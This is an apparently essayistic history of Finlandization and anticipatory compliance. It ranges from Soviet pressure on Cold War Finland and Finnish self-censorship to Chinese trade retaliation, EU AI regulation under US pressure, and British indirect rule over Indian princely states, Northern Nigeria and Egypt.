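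### Crises and bargains, 1955–1971

In 1955 the Soviet government wanted to extend the treaty, which gave Finland bargaining power. Paasikivi went to Moscow in September and agreed to another twenty years. In exchange, the Soviet Union returned Porkkala nearly four decades before its lease ran out. Soviet troops left the country, and Finland joined the United Nations and the Nordic Council, a forum of the Nordic parliaments and governments.

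Kekkonen succeeded Paasikivi in 1956 and faced his first crisis two years later. The communists' front came first in the 1958 election, but the other parties left it out of a coalition led by a Social Democrat, Karl-August Fagerholm. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that a "night frost" had come over relations, which gave the Night Frost crisis its name. Moscow recalled its ambassador and put economic pressure on Finland. It said it objected to particular Social Democrats, but fear of West Germany during the crisis over Berlin also played a part, according to Country Studies. Kekkonen ended the dispute by pulling his own Agrarian party out of the coalition, which brought the government down. Ekedahl (1972), in *"Finlandization" in Action*, a study for the CIA, dates a Soviet veto over Finnish governments from this episode. The Finns concluded that they could not maintain a cabinet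 that Moscow opposed, and chose not to try again.

The Note Crisis was more dangerous. On 30 October 1961, during another confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet government sent Finland a note proposing military consultations under the treaty. It cited West German depots in Denmark and Norway, a German naval command that had moved to the Baltic, and plans for a joint German-Danish command. Finland was also due to elect a president in two and a half months, and the Social Democrats and several other parties had united behind Olavi Honka to challenge Kekkonen.

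Kekkonen dissolved parliament and flew to Novosibirsk in Siberia to see Khrushchev. Honka withdrew from the race while Kekkonen was away. In the communiqué of 25 November, Kekkonen accepted the Soviet view of the German threat and Khrushchev expressed confidence in Finland's ability to manage its neutrality, according to Finland 100. The consultations never took place, and in return Finland agreed to watch security developments in northern Europe. Möttölä (2021), in *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition*, considers this role a possible concession but also a justification for the more active neutrality that followed. Kekkonen had kept Soviet officers out of Finnish defence planning, but he had also won re-election with the help of a foreign government.

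The Social Democrats learned from these defeats. Moscow considered them too hostile to govern until 1966, when it accepted them in a coalition that also included the communists. By the end of the decade they had moved much closer to the Soviet line on foreign policy. Väinö Leskinen, one of their leaders, who had been near the top of the list of people to arrest in 1948, went to Moscow with Kekkonen in 1970 as foreign minister.

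Finnish voters moved clearly to the right in the parliamentary election of March 1970. The Soviets indicated that they did not want the coalition to change, and Finnish politicians formed a new government from the same parties as the old one. Ekedahl calls this the most blatant use of the Soviet veto. The election had little effect on who governed, even though nobody had falsified a vote or arrested a candidate.

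Later that year Soviet interference went too far even for Kekkonen. Finnish leaders believed the new Soviet ambassador, Alexei Belyakov, was directing the hard-line wing of the Finnish Communist Party in a campaign against the government. In December the communists in the cabinet opposed Kekkonen's plan for wage and price controls, and he complained to Moscow. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, hurried to Helsinki to calm him. The Soviets soon withdrew Belyakov and made sure both wings of the party supported the plan, which showed that the Soviet leadership valued Kekkonen more than its own party in Finland. The communists left the government over another dispute in March 1971.

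### Trade with East and West

Paasikivi reluctantly turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947 because of Soviet opposition. Finland still received more than $100 million in credits from the American Export-Import Bank. After that, the Finns repeatedly sought access to Western markets and balanced this with gestures to the East.

On a visit to Helsinki in 1959, the Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan said that joining the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which Britain and the Scandinavian counthad helped to found, was a matter for the Finnish government, but added that the Soviet Union opposed such blocs, Time reported. Finland still became an associate member in 1961, but it withdrew from a planned Nordic customs union at the last minute in 1970 because of Soviet objections.

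An agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, mattered far more. Finland's main customers and competitors were joining the EEC, and the Finnish forest industry stood to lose badly without access to its market. On a trip in July 1970, Kekkonen offered the Soviets another extension of the 1948 treaty. According to an American *Intelligence Information Cable* (1970), published by the Office of the Historian, he got them to accept the word "neutrality" and tacitly consent to talks with the EEC, and privately called the trip his greatest victory over them.

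Ekedahl wrote in 1972 that the Finns had apparently received no explicit Soviet approval for an agreement with the EEC. Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi report that Soviet leaders stopped acknowledging Finnish neutrality after they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and did not recognise it without reservations until Mikhail Gorbachev visited Helsinki in 1989.

Finnish negotiators initialled the EEC agreement in July 1972, but the government resigned rather than take responsibility for signing it. Finland signed it in 1973 and made an agreement with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, the same year. Parliament also passed a special law that year to extend Kekkonen's term by four years without an election. Ekedahl had already attributed the plan for an extension largely to the need for a president whom Moscow trusted.

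The whole Soviet bloc accounted for 22 percent of Finnish trade in 1959, according to Time. The Soviet Union alone took about 18 percent of Finland's exports in 1960 and about 12 percent by 1972, according to Ekedahl. Its share rose to around a quarter in the early 1980s because Finland paid for Soviet oil mostly in goods, and higher oil prices meant more orders for Finnish factories. Country Studies gives 20 to 25 percent as the usual range for the whole post-war period, which looks too high for the years around 1970. By any of these figures, Finland sold most of its exports to the West.

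### How far Soviet influence reached

The CIA commissioned Ekedahl's study because Western officials feared that Soviet diplomacy would make all of Western Europe behave like Finland. She concluded that the Finns had "ingeniously maintained their independence", but that it was limited. They ran their own country and chose their own leaders within bounds that Moscow set. Finland had no Soviet troops and belonged to neither Comecon nor the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Since 1948, its other parties had kept the communists out of internal security and defence.

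Ekedahl attributed Soviet leverage to the threat of a hostile reaction, combined with the Finns' habit of accepting Soviet influence as inevitable. They no longer asked what Moscow would actually do in a given case. By 1972 she thought an invasion unlikely and severe economic sanctions too embarrassing for a Soviet government that was courting Western Europe. If Moscow vetoed Finland's EEC agreement, the main thing stopping the Finns from ignoring the veto would be "psychological inhibition".

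Ekedahl had no access to Soviet archives and may have underrated the danger. A Finnish president who misjudged the Soviet response would have put the country at risk, and Soviet tanks had entered Prague only four years earlier. But her account explains why the veto lasted, because each time the Finns complied in advance, they gave up a chance to find out whether they had to.

| Question | Finland, 1956–1989 |
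|---|---|
| Who controls defence? | Finland did, with a conscript army and no foreign troops. The 1947 peace treaty limited its forces, and the 1948 treaty obliged it to resist an attack on the Soviet Union through its territory. |
| Who controls foreign policy? | Finland made its own decisions within Soviet limits. It joined the United Nations and EFTA but could not join a Western alliance. |
| Who controls domestic government? | Finns elected their parliament, and their courts and constitution remained in force. Moscow could keep parties out of the cabinet, and its support helped Kekkonen stay president for 25 years. |
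| Who controls the economy and technology? | Finland did, as a market economy that traded mainly with the West. Soviet oil and orders gave Moscow a means of pressure. |
| Who controls public speech? | The state had no official censorship of criticism of the Soviet Union, but editors and broadcasters restrained themselves. |
| Who controls the way out? | The Soviet Union did in practice. Finland could legally let the treaty lapse but feared the response, and replaced it only in 1992. |

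### Why Moscow settled for less

Many Finns credit their army with sparing the country a communist government. Soviet leaders had seen their troops take heavy losses in Finland in the Winter War and again in 1944, and Rentola thinks that this experience influenced them in 1948. That summer, Paasikivi told communist members of parliament that the Soviet Union would "first have to kill half a million Finns and me." But willingness to fight cannot be the whole explanation. Poles also resisted fiercely and still ended up with a communist government, because the Soviet army crossed their country on the way to Berlin. Finnish resistance worked because it kept that army out when Stalin needed it more urgently elsewhere.

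Paasikivi thought the Soviet Union wanted only to be sure that nobody could attack Leningrad through Finland, and had no need to run the country if Finns gave it that assurance. The return of Porkkala fits this view. The events of early 1948 fit it less well, because Stalin first asked for a treaty on the Hungarian model and his lieutenants prepared Finnish communists to take power. He seems to have wanted more than security but settled for it when the rest became difficult to get.

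In 1948 Sweden belonged to neither bloc, and a Soviet takeover of Finland might have driven it into an alliance with the Western powers. Rentola lists Sweden among the reasons for Stalin's restraint. Finnish governments, however, never treated this as a guarantee. According to Möttölä, they disliked the theory that any change in one Nordic country would automatically produce a counter-move in another, because it would have limited their freedom to choose.

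Kekkonen's skill explains less than his admirers believed. The 1948 treaty and the return of Porkkala both came before his presidency, although he helped to negotiate the treaty. In 1958 he gave the Soviets the result they wanted, and in 1961 their pressure removed his rival. His personal standing helped Finland in smaller matters, such as getting rid of Belyakov, and probably in the long effort to reach an agreement with the EEC. But he was bargaining over the limits of an independence Finland already had. Hungary's non-communist prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, also tried to accommodate Moscow, after his party had won 57 percent of the vote in 1945. With Soviet troops in the country, the communists forced him out within two years.

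## Self-censorship and the dispute over the word Finlandization

In the 1970s, most Finnish newspapers avoided criticising the Soviet Union, even though they were free by law. Newspapers in communist Hungary, by contrast, printed what the ruling party allowed. The Finnish practice is anticipatory compliance, which means doing what you expect a stronger power to want before it asks. Western critics called it Finlandization, and people still argue about whether the name was fair.

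### Compliance without orders

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions". If people change their behaviour because of what a powerful actor might do, that actor has influenced them without doing anything. A historian who later looks for a threat or an order may not find one.

Suppose an editor believes that a critical article has a 1 in 50 chance of provoking a Soviet protest. Printing it would bring the newspaper 1 point of benefit, and a protest would do 100 points of harm. The expected harm is 2 points, which exceeds the benefit, so the editor drops the article even though a protest is unlikely. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be only 0.1 points and the article would be worth printing, but the editor can learn this only by printing such articles.

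Vague limits make people more cautious. In 2002 Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, compared China's censors to an anaconda coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves, and the people below have to guess what would disturb it. Finnish publishers had a similar problem, because the limits shifted. In 1963 a leading Helsinki firm published Alexander Solzhenitsyn's labour-camp novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, with one letter on the cover formed from barbed wire. A decade later the same firm turned down his *Gulag Archipelago*, as Holmila and Ahonen (2022) recount in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. In *The Moscow Summit* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), the foreign editor of Finland's largest newspaper said the publisher had feared antagonising Moscow.

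Finns also had reason to fear each other. Yuri Deryabin, a Soviet diplomat who became Russia's first ambassador to Helsinki, wrote in his memoir that Moscow sorted Finnish politicians into friends and opponents. Finnish leaders, including President Urho Kekkonen, knew this and used it against their rivals. Singleton (1981), in *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, quotes a 1960 speech in which Kekkonen told members of parliament that anyone against him was against friendship with the Soviet Union, treating ordinary opposition as a danger to the country. Before the 1982 presidential election, the chairman of the Centre Party discussed with Soviet contacts which trade deals might help the party's candidate. The Finnish analyst Virkki writes in *"Finlandization" was malignant for Finland and might be even worse for Ukraine* that Eastern intelligence services had by then built up contacts in all the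 major parties. A politician could damage a rival by complaining privately to such a contact.

Holmila and Ahonen conclude that the Finns themselves, more than the Soviets, limited Finnish sovereignty. Their best evidence comes from cases in which Finns resisted Soviet pressure. President Paasikivi kept a Social Democratic government in office from 1949 to 1951 despite constant Soviet criticism. When the Soviet Union pressed for closer military ties, including joint exercises, in 1974 and again in 1978, the Finns refused and the Soviets backed down. In 1985 the Soviet ambassador and Kekkonen's successor, Mauno Koivisto, both tried to stop the publication of Paasikivi's diaries, which were often bitterly anti-Soviet. The diaries were published anyway, and the Soviets did no more than protest.

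These cases show that Finland had more room than it used, but not how much more, because Finnish leaders presumably chose to refuse where they expected to succeed. Soviet pressure had brought down a Finnish government in the Night Frost crisis of 1958.

### What Finns left unsaid

The first restrictions were direct orders. Between 1944 and 1946, the Soviet side of the Allied Control Commission had public libraries remove more than 1,700 books it considered anti-Soviet, and booksellers received lists of forbidden titles. Finns could still own and read these books but could not reprint or distribute them.

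After the Commission left in 1947, Finns did the censoring themselves. The state still censored criticism of the Soviet Union mainly in film. In the early 1960s the Finnish film board banned Billy Wilder's Berlin comedy *One, Two, Three* and the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*. It also banned the 1970 film of *Ivan Denisovich*, by a Finnish director, although Finns had been able to buy the novel for seven years. As late as 1986 it banned *Born American*, an action film by another Finnish director, Renny Harlin.

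Newspapers had no such board. The historian Esko Salminen studied their coverage of the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1991 and found that self-censorship was heaviest in the 1970s (*The Silenced Media*, 1999). Kekkonen encouraged it by sending angry letters to editors. He also wrote columns in the magazine *Suomen Kuvalehti* under the pen name Liimatainen, which he shared with a few associates, according to Rainio-Niemi (2023) in *Puolueettomuus ja suomettuminen* ("Neutrality and Finlandization"). Readers of a column defending Finnish foreign policy therefore could not be sure whether the president had written it.

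Public accounts of history changed too. In a 1973 speech, Kekkonen suggested that Finland could have avoided the Winter War by accepting a Soviet treaty in 1938, and during that decade it became taboo to say in public that the Soviet Union had invaded. Finns learned from revised schoolbooks that their independence had been a gift from Lenin. Tauno Tiusanen, an economist who described how badly the Soviet economy was doing, decided it was best to leave the country.

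Finland was less silent about Soviet invasions than its reputation suggests. Holmila and Ahonen write that it stayed officially silent about the invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. But Singleton points out that the Finnish government called for troops to leave Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980, without directly criticizing the Soviet Union. Finland abstained when the UN General Assembly voted in January 1980 to deplore the invasion of Afghanistan. A Western diplomat told Time in 1981 that Kekkonen had anticipated Soviet objections for so long that "it became a habit".

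Self-censorship was strongest among politicians, editors and others with careers to protect. Most Finns kept watching Western films and buying Western goods. 92 percent studied English as a second language, while employers struggled to find staff who spoke Russian.

### The price of offending China

Nobody can measure what the Soviet Union would have done to a bolder Finland. Chinese reactions are easier to study because many countries have offended China in the same way and can be compared with countries that have not.

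*Paying a Visit* (2013), by the economists Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, tests whether countries export less to China after their leaders meet the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader whom China regards as a separatist. It covers the exports of 159 countries to China from 1991 to 2008. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and looks for a shortfall after a meeting. Because leaders may agree to a meeting only when they have little to lose, the paper also uses the number of Tibet support groups in each country and the Dalai Lama's travel pattern, which affect the chance of a meeting but shouldn't affect trade directly.

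They found that a meeting between the Dalai Lama and a head of state or government cut exports to China by roughly 8 to 17 percent, depending on the method. The loss fell mainly on machinery and transport equipment and disappeared in the second year. The effect appeared only after Hu Jintao came to power in 2002. For a country whose exports to China are worth 1 percent of its GDP, a 17 percent drop would amount to less than 0.2 percent of GDP for a year or so. Governments that avoid the Dalai Lama to protect their whole economy are probably overestimating the danger, though a single machinery exporter may not be.

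In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. The committee is independent of the Norwegian government, but China responded by freezing political relations with Norway for six years. In *Too Big to Fault?* (2020), the Norwegian economist Ivar Kolstad estimated that Norway's direct exports to China from 2011 to 2013 were between $780 million and $1.3 billion lower than they would have been without the prize. He used a synthetic control, a combination of other countries that tracks Norway until the prize and then shows what would probably have happened without it. Kolstad also found that Norway moved closer to China in UN votes on human rights.

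Norwegian government ministers declined to meet the Dalai Lama when he visited Oslo in May 2014, as did the speaker of parliament, who had once led its Tibet committee. In December 2016 Norway and China restored relations with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. By then the Norwegian government knew the consequences of offending China because it had faced them for years. Other European governments could learn from Norway's experience without being punished themselves, and if they then kept quiet, their silence would not appear in trade statistics. Studies of sanctions therefore probably understate how much influence a patron has.

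### Who coined the word, and against whom

Writers usually credit the word to Richard Löwenthal, a political scientist in West Berlin, but they disagree about when he coined it. Sariola's *Finland and Finlandization* gives 1961. Singleton cites an article that Löwenthal published in the magazine *Encounter* in December 1962. *Europe: The Specter of Finlandization*, by the historian Walter Laqueur, reports that Löwenthal told *Time* in 1974 that he had probably first used the word in 1966. The 1962 date has better support than 1961 because Singleton cites a published article for it.

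But Löwenthal did not invent the word, which Rainio-Niemi traces to Austria in the early 1950s, when Soviet, American, British and French troops still occupied the country. Austria's foreign minister, Karl Gruber, warned in 1952 that Finland gave up a lot for its relative freedom and that only its remote location protected it. Rainio-Niemi finds *Finnlandisierung* in Gruber's 1953 memoirs, where it means a growing dependence that gradually reduces a country's freedom. Laqueur thought that Gruber had described the condition without naming it.

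Gruber's chancellor, Julius Raab, was more curious about the Finnish example. In August 1953 Raab asked Kekkonen, then on holiday in Austria, whether the Soviets kept their agreements. Kekkonen said they did, as long as the text left nothing to interpretation. Gruber lost his post within weeks of publishing his memoirs, which accused Raab of being soft on the Soviet Union.

The word became famous in West Germany. Chancellor Willy Brandt's Ostpolitik, or "eastern policy", sought better relations with the Soviet bloc from 1969. Conservatives led by Franz Josef Strauss warned that the policy would Finlandize West Germany, and perhaps all of Western Europe. Few of them had much interest in how Finland worked.

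Finns resented this. In November 1968 the Centre Party newspaper *Suomenmaa* accused West Germans of exploiting Finland's position for their own ends. The Liimatainen columns complained about the word for years. In August 1972 the American ambassador in Bonn used it on West German radio, mainly to say that a Finlandized Europe was improbable. The Finnish Foreign Ministry asked the American embassy in Helsinki whether US policy had changed. In a telegram published by the Department of State, the embassy advised Washington that it owed the Finns no explanation. The embassy called the term "eminently correct" for a country that was in many ways subject to Soviet influence, but said its staff did not use it locally, "for obvious reasons".

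The fullest reply in English came from Fred Singleton, a British academic who had visited Finland regularly since 1949. He argued that the 1948 treaty obliged Finland only to defend its own territory and that the country remained a lively democracy with a market economy. He proposed removing the word "Finlandization" from international politics and treating it as a myth. Singleton was right that nobody was turning Finland into a Soviet republic, but this was the easiest version of the charge to refute. He said little about newspapers or schoolbooks, and he described all six major parties' support for Kekkonen in 1978 as a success of Kekkonen's policy without asking why no major party opposed him.

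### From insult to model

By 1988 "Finlandization" had taken on a hopeful meaning. With Mikhail Gorbachev in power, some American analysts wondered whether Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary could become more like Finland, friendly to Moscow but free at home. Soviet officials reportedly liked the idea too, because unreliable allies were expensive. Ronald Reagan, who in 1980 had warned that NATO countries might have to "accept Finlandization", praised Finland's neutrality when he stopped in Helsinki in May 1988. A Finnish official, Alpo Rusi, told the Los Angeles Times that the Finnish experience was "not exportable". His view had a geographic basis, since Finland lay between the Soviet Union and neutral Sweden, while Poland lay between the Soviet Union and Germany.

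The word was therefore an insult to West Germans, but to Poles it described an improvement on their position. It has also had opposite meanings for Ukraine, as a way out of Russian control and as a way back into it. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, two former US national security advisers, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Henry Kissinger, recommended something like the Finnish model, in which Ukraine would build ties with the West but avoid hostility towards Russia. Critics had a strong objection, which was that Ukraine had already been non-aligned by law when Russia attacked it. The idea returned in February 2022, when reporters attributed it to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, apparently by misquoting him. Virkki objected that Finlandization had gone together with political and business corruption, which Ukrainians had rebelled against in 2014.

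Holmila and Ahonen argue more narrowly that Finland could bargain only because it had first fought well. They also think the danger to Ukraine would come late. Finns who remembered the war resisted Soviet ideas, and the worst excesses came with the generation that grew up after it. A neutral Ukraine might therefore look safe for decades and then become Finlandized in the 2040s or 2050s.

President Joe Biden used the word in its old German sense in 2022, when he said Vladimir Putin had tried to Finlandize NATO and got the "NATO-ization of Finland" instead. Finland joined the alliance in April 2023. The Globalist's *Finlandization* (2026) reverses the word's meaning by recommending the Finnish mindset to the rest of Europe. But it is praising today's Finland, which has conscription, large reserves and NATO membership. It also uses the word in its old sense, calling Germany the country that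 is still most Finlandized.

### What the silence bought

The case for Finnish restraint is that protest would have achieved little and put a lot at risk. Western governments condemned the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia but did nothing to stop them, and a Finnish condemnation would not have freed anyone. By keeping quiet, Finland protected its elections and its trade with the West, and it built a welfare state like those of its Scandinavian neighbours. Its 1973 trade agreement with the European Economic Community later made it easier to join the European Union. A government responsible for nearly five million people could reasonably decide that it had no right to risk all this for a symbolic protest.

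The case against self-censorship is that it spread beyond foreign policy. Paasikivi had expected Finns to understand his policy and avoid needless hostility, but he accepted that some would disagree with it, whereas Kekkonen demanded agreement. When some members of parliament opposed the 1973 law that extended his term without an election, its supporters portrayed them as the extreme right. Self-censorship also kept Finns from learning things they needed to know. The collapse of Soviet trade in 1991 helped push Finland into a severe depression, and a country that had listened to economists like Tiusanen might have been better prepared. As early as October 1946, Paasikivi wrote in his diary that living with lies was destroying "the soul of our nation".

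The defence is convincing for votes at the UN, where the Soviet Union was watching and Finland had something to lose. It is much weaker for the schoolbooks and the treatment of Kekkonen's opponents, which mainly helped some Finns compete with others. Little happened when the diaries appeared in 1985, but it would be unfair to judge an editor of 1970 by that, because no editor then could have known that Gorbachev was coming.

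### Did Brussels soften its AI rules for Washington?

The European Union is a current test case. In 2025 it withdrew or proposed delaying several rules on AI while the US government was attacking its digital laws. That August, President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries that regulated or taxed American technology companies. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, denied that it was giving in. As with Finland, the denial is weak evidence, because officials who comply in advance can truthfully say that nobody ordered them to.

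| Evidence | Suggests American pressure | Suggests domestic reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Mainly large American companies | European companies at least as much |
| Timing | Plans change soon after a threat, with no other new facts | Plans or demands for change came before the threat |
| Comparable cases | Cases against American companies slow down while Chinese or European ones go ahead | All cases slow down |
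| Internal papers | Trade officials ask for changes in order to avoid tariffs | Officials cite costs, missing standards or lobbying at home |

The largest proposed change looks mostly domestic. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. More than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's competitiveness report, called for one in September. Many of the firms that would benefit are European banks, manufacturers and employers. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall most directly on American AI developers, had taken effect on schedule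 in August 2025.

The timing of a decision can also mislead. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it was dropping a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris the same day, but the Commission had prepared the work programme containing the decision before he spoke, and member states had long been divided over the law. Officials may still have known what Washington wanted when they prepared the programme.

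The signs of pressure are clearer in enforcement. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a fine against Google while Brussels waited for Washington to cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. In April it had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Apple would have been well over €30 billion. The small fines could reflect pressure or normal practice, since regulators seldom go near the maximum for a first offence. But a Finlandized Commission would hardly have fined Elon Musk's X €120 million in December 2025, knowing how Washington would react. The US government soon barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

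The two explanations can both be true. European companies that wanted lighter rules for their own reasons could now also argue that strict rules would provoke Washington, much as Finnish politicians used Soviet displeasure against their rivals. The most useful cases to find are therefore investigations that the Commission considered but never opened. Only its internal papers, or officials willing to talk, could show whether fear of tariffs was the reason.

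## British protectorates and the Indian princely states

An Indian prince had a British official, the Resident, living in his capital to tell him what Britain wanted, whereas Finnish politicians had to guess what Moscow wanted. Residents were central to indirect rule, in which a dominant power governs a territory through its existing rulers and has its own officials supervise them. Britain controlled about two fifths of India this way until 1947 and adapted the system for Egypt and much of Africa.

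An Indian state typically lost its independence in four steps:

1. Its ruler signed a treaty that gave up independent relations with other powers.
2. He accepted a permanent force of British-commanded troops and paid for it.
3. He received a Resident at his court, who was formally a diplomat.
4. The Resident's advice hardened into instructions, because the ruler had come to depend on British troops for his throne.

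Historians call these treaties subsidiary alliances, after the subsidy the ruler paid for the troops. The treaties did not provide for the last step.

### Hyderabad's treaty of 1798

In 1795 the Nizam, who ruled Hyderabad in south-central India, lost a war against the Marathas, a confederacy of Hindu rulers. The British East India Company had stayed out of it, and the Nizam came to rely on an army corps under French officers. This alarmed the Company, because Britain was at war with France and Tipu Sultan of Mysore was seeking a French alliance. The Nizam wanted more British troops and the Company wanted the French gone, so on 1 September 1798 they signed a treaty with these main terms:

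- The Company would keep 6,000 infantry, with artillery, in Hyderabad permanently. They would protect the Nizam and his heirs and put down rebels, but would not collect his taxes.
- The Nizam would pay 2,417,100 rupees a year in four instalments. If he fell behind, the Company could deduct the arrears from the tribute it owed him for some coastal districts.
- He would dismiss his French officers and employ no other Europeans without the Company's consent.
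- If he quarrelled with the Peshwa, the leading Maratha ruler, the Company could settle the dispute and he had to accept its decision.

In a separate article, the Nizam and the Company each promised not to correspond with the Peshwa on important matters without the other's consent. The next month, British troops surrounded the French-led corps and disarmed it without a battle.

A second treaty, in October 1800, enlarged the British force to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. The Company promised to defend Hyderabad's territory as it would its own. In exchange, the Nizam permanently gave up the land he had gained in two wars against Mysore, and agreed not to attack anyone or negotiate with any other power without consulting the Company. The Company also declared in the treaty that it had "no manner of concern" with his family, subjects or servants, over whom he was "absolute".

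On paper, the Nizam had traded control of his foreign policy for security and kept everything else, but he had also made the alliance very hard to leave. He had disbanded his most modern troops and given away land that could have paid for new ones, and the strongest army in his country took its orders from the Company.

### How advice became instruction

The promise not to interfere lasted less than four years. In 1804 the Company pressed the Nizam into appointing its choice of chief minister, according to the Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry into relations with the princes. In 1820, when cultivation was declining and people were leaving the state, the Company appointed British officers to supervise the districts. Later its directors in London had the Resident warn the Nizam that they could not remain "indifferent spectators" of misrule and that he might have to change his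 minister.

The committee presents these steps as a response to disorder. The disorder was real, but the alliance had helped to cause it. Thomas Munro, one of the Company's most experienced administrators, warned in 1817 that having a subsidiary force tended to make any government weak and oppressive. Indians had traditionally removed bad rulers through palace coups, rebellion or foreign conquest, but British troops now prevented all three.

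British officials concluded instead that protecting a ruler gave them the right to correct him. In the 1870s they sent a commission to investigate the government of the Gaekwar, the ruler of Baroda in western India. When he protested, the viceroy replied that British troops upheld the Gaekwar's rule, so Britain shared responsibility for any misrule and had a duty to end it. The British deposed him in 1875 and put a twelve-year-old relative on the throne.

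The threat of being deposed made a Resident's advice hard to ignore. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) counts 21 states out of 71 in which the British deposed a ruler between 1858 and 1947. Under Lord Curzon, an especially active viceroy, fifteen rulers abdicated under pressure or temporarily lost their powers in about six years. A brother, son or cousin usually took a deposed ruler's place, so the dynasty survived.

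### Paramountcy

After the rebellion of 1857, the British Crown took over the Company's role in India. It promised to annex no more states and to recognise heirs whom the princes adopted. In return it claimed paramountcy, a supremacy over every state in India that went beyond what the treaties gave it.

In 1891, amid a violent dispute over the throne of Manipur, near the Burmese border, the state's army commander and prime minister had a British commissioner and four officers beheaded. At their trial, defence counsel argued that Manipur was independent, so its leaders could not be guilty of waging war against the Queen. The government answered that international law had "no bearing" on its relations with the Indian states, and that armed resistance to a British order was rebellion.

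In 1926 the Nizam of Hyderabad wanted to recover Berar, a province that Hyderabad had handed over to the British in 1853 because it owed them money for troops. He claimed the right to negotiate as an equal. The viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that no Indian ruler had that right, because British supremacy did not rest only on treaties and "exists independently of them". Britain would decide every dispute between itself and a state, and a court of arbitration could only offer advice.

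A year earlier, a British minister, Earl Winterton, had told Parliament that rulers such as the Nizam were generally free to choose their ministers and run their internal affairs (Hansard, 1925). This fairly described everyday government in the large states, but Britain could withdraw that freedom whenever it judged that its own interests or those of a state's people required it. Republican theorists call this kind of power domination.

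The princes tried to get the limits of British rights in writing. In 1919 officials listed 23 kinds of interference the states complained about, and ten years later the two sides had agreed on procedures for nine of them. In 1927 a group of princes asked for a full inquiry, which led to the Indian States Committee. The committee concluded that paramountcy was impossible to define. This suited the British, because with any definition the princes would have known where British rights ended.

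### From Hyderabad to a few acres

The committee counted 562 states and estates with 68.7 million people. Excluding Burma, they covered two fifths of India's area and held about a fifth of its population. Only forty had treaties with Britain. Hyderabad was nearly the size of Great Britain and had 12.5 million people. Some holdings on the Kathiawar peninsula in the west covered a few acres and brought in no more than a craftsman's income.

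The princely states' powers varied as much as their size. The rulers of "first-class" states could sentence their own subjects to death, though not British subjects, but those of "third-class" states could try only civil cases over small sums. In Kathiawar and neighbouring Gujarat, 286 of the smallest estates lacked even that much control. The British representative grouped them under officials he chose, who ran courts and handled revenue.

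At the other extreme, some large states moved ahead of British India in education. Travancore, in the far south, announced free primary education in 1817, and Iyer writes that Baroda was probably the first to make it compulsory, in 1892. The British did not pass a similar law in the nearby Central Provinces until 1920. Yet even the most admired states owed their freedom to British decisions. The British had installed Baroda's reforming ruler as a boy in 1875. They had also taken over Mysore's administration in 1831 and did not return it to the ruling family for fifty years.

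Britain also kept control of the networks that connected the states. In 1909 the viceroy, Lord Minto, described British policy as non-interference "with rare exceptions", but he set apart railways, telegraphs and other "services of an imperial character". A prince could decide how to run his schools, but Britain claimed the final say over the telegraph lines he used to contact other princes.

### Lugard's emirs in Northern Nigeria

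In India, Britain signed most of the important treaties before it became supreme, but in Northern Nigeria it conquered first and set terms afterwards. Frederick Lugard, the first British High Commissioner there, defeated the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Islamic state, in 1903. He told its leaders that the right to appoint rulers and levy taxes, which their ancestors had won by conquest, now belonged to Britain. He kept most of the caliphate's system of government and filled its offices with emirs who accepted his terms.

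Each emir received a letter of appointment and a British Resident to supervise him. He collected taxes, passed a share to the colonial government, and ran courts under Islamic law, but could not keep an army. This arrangement was practical for Lugard, who had only a few hundred British officials to govern perhaps ten million people. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922), he described British officials and African chiefs as parts of a single government, each with defined duties. An emir had less protection than the Nizam because he held his office from the British and had no old treaty between equals to cite against them.

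### The veiled protectorate in Egypt

Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 to put down a nationalist revolt led by an army officer, Ahmed Urabi. Egypt legally remained a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary ruler, the khedive. Britain did not want to provoke the Ottomans or the French by annexing it, and repeatedly promised to leave. The British official Alfred Milner later called this arrangement a "veiled protectorate".

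Lord Dufferin, who planned the new administration, put European advisers in every branch but left all the public positions to Egyptians. *Europe and Africa* calls the advisers' status "extra-legal", because no law gave them authority. An adviser without legal powers can still govern if ministers dare not ignore the advice, and there is a similar concern about governments that consult foreign AI systems.

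In late 1883, after rebels in the Sudan destroyed an Egyptian army, Britain wanted Egypt to give up the territory, but the prime minister, Sharif Pasha, refused. On 4 January 1884 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, wrote to Sir Evelyn Baring, Britain's representative in Cairo. According to a summary in Hansard (1903), Granville told him to make clear that Britain must insist on its recommended policy on important questions affecting Egypt's administration and safety, and that ministers who did not follow it would have to "cease to hold their offices". Sharif resigned within days. The Spectator reported in February that the British government had felt free to insist on a new ministry only once the defeat had made it impossible to hold the Sudan.

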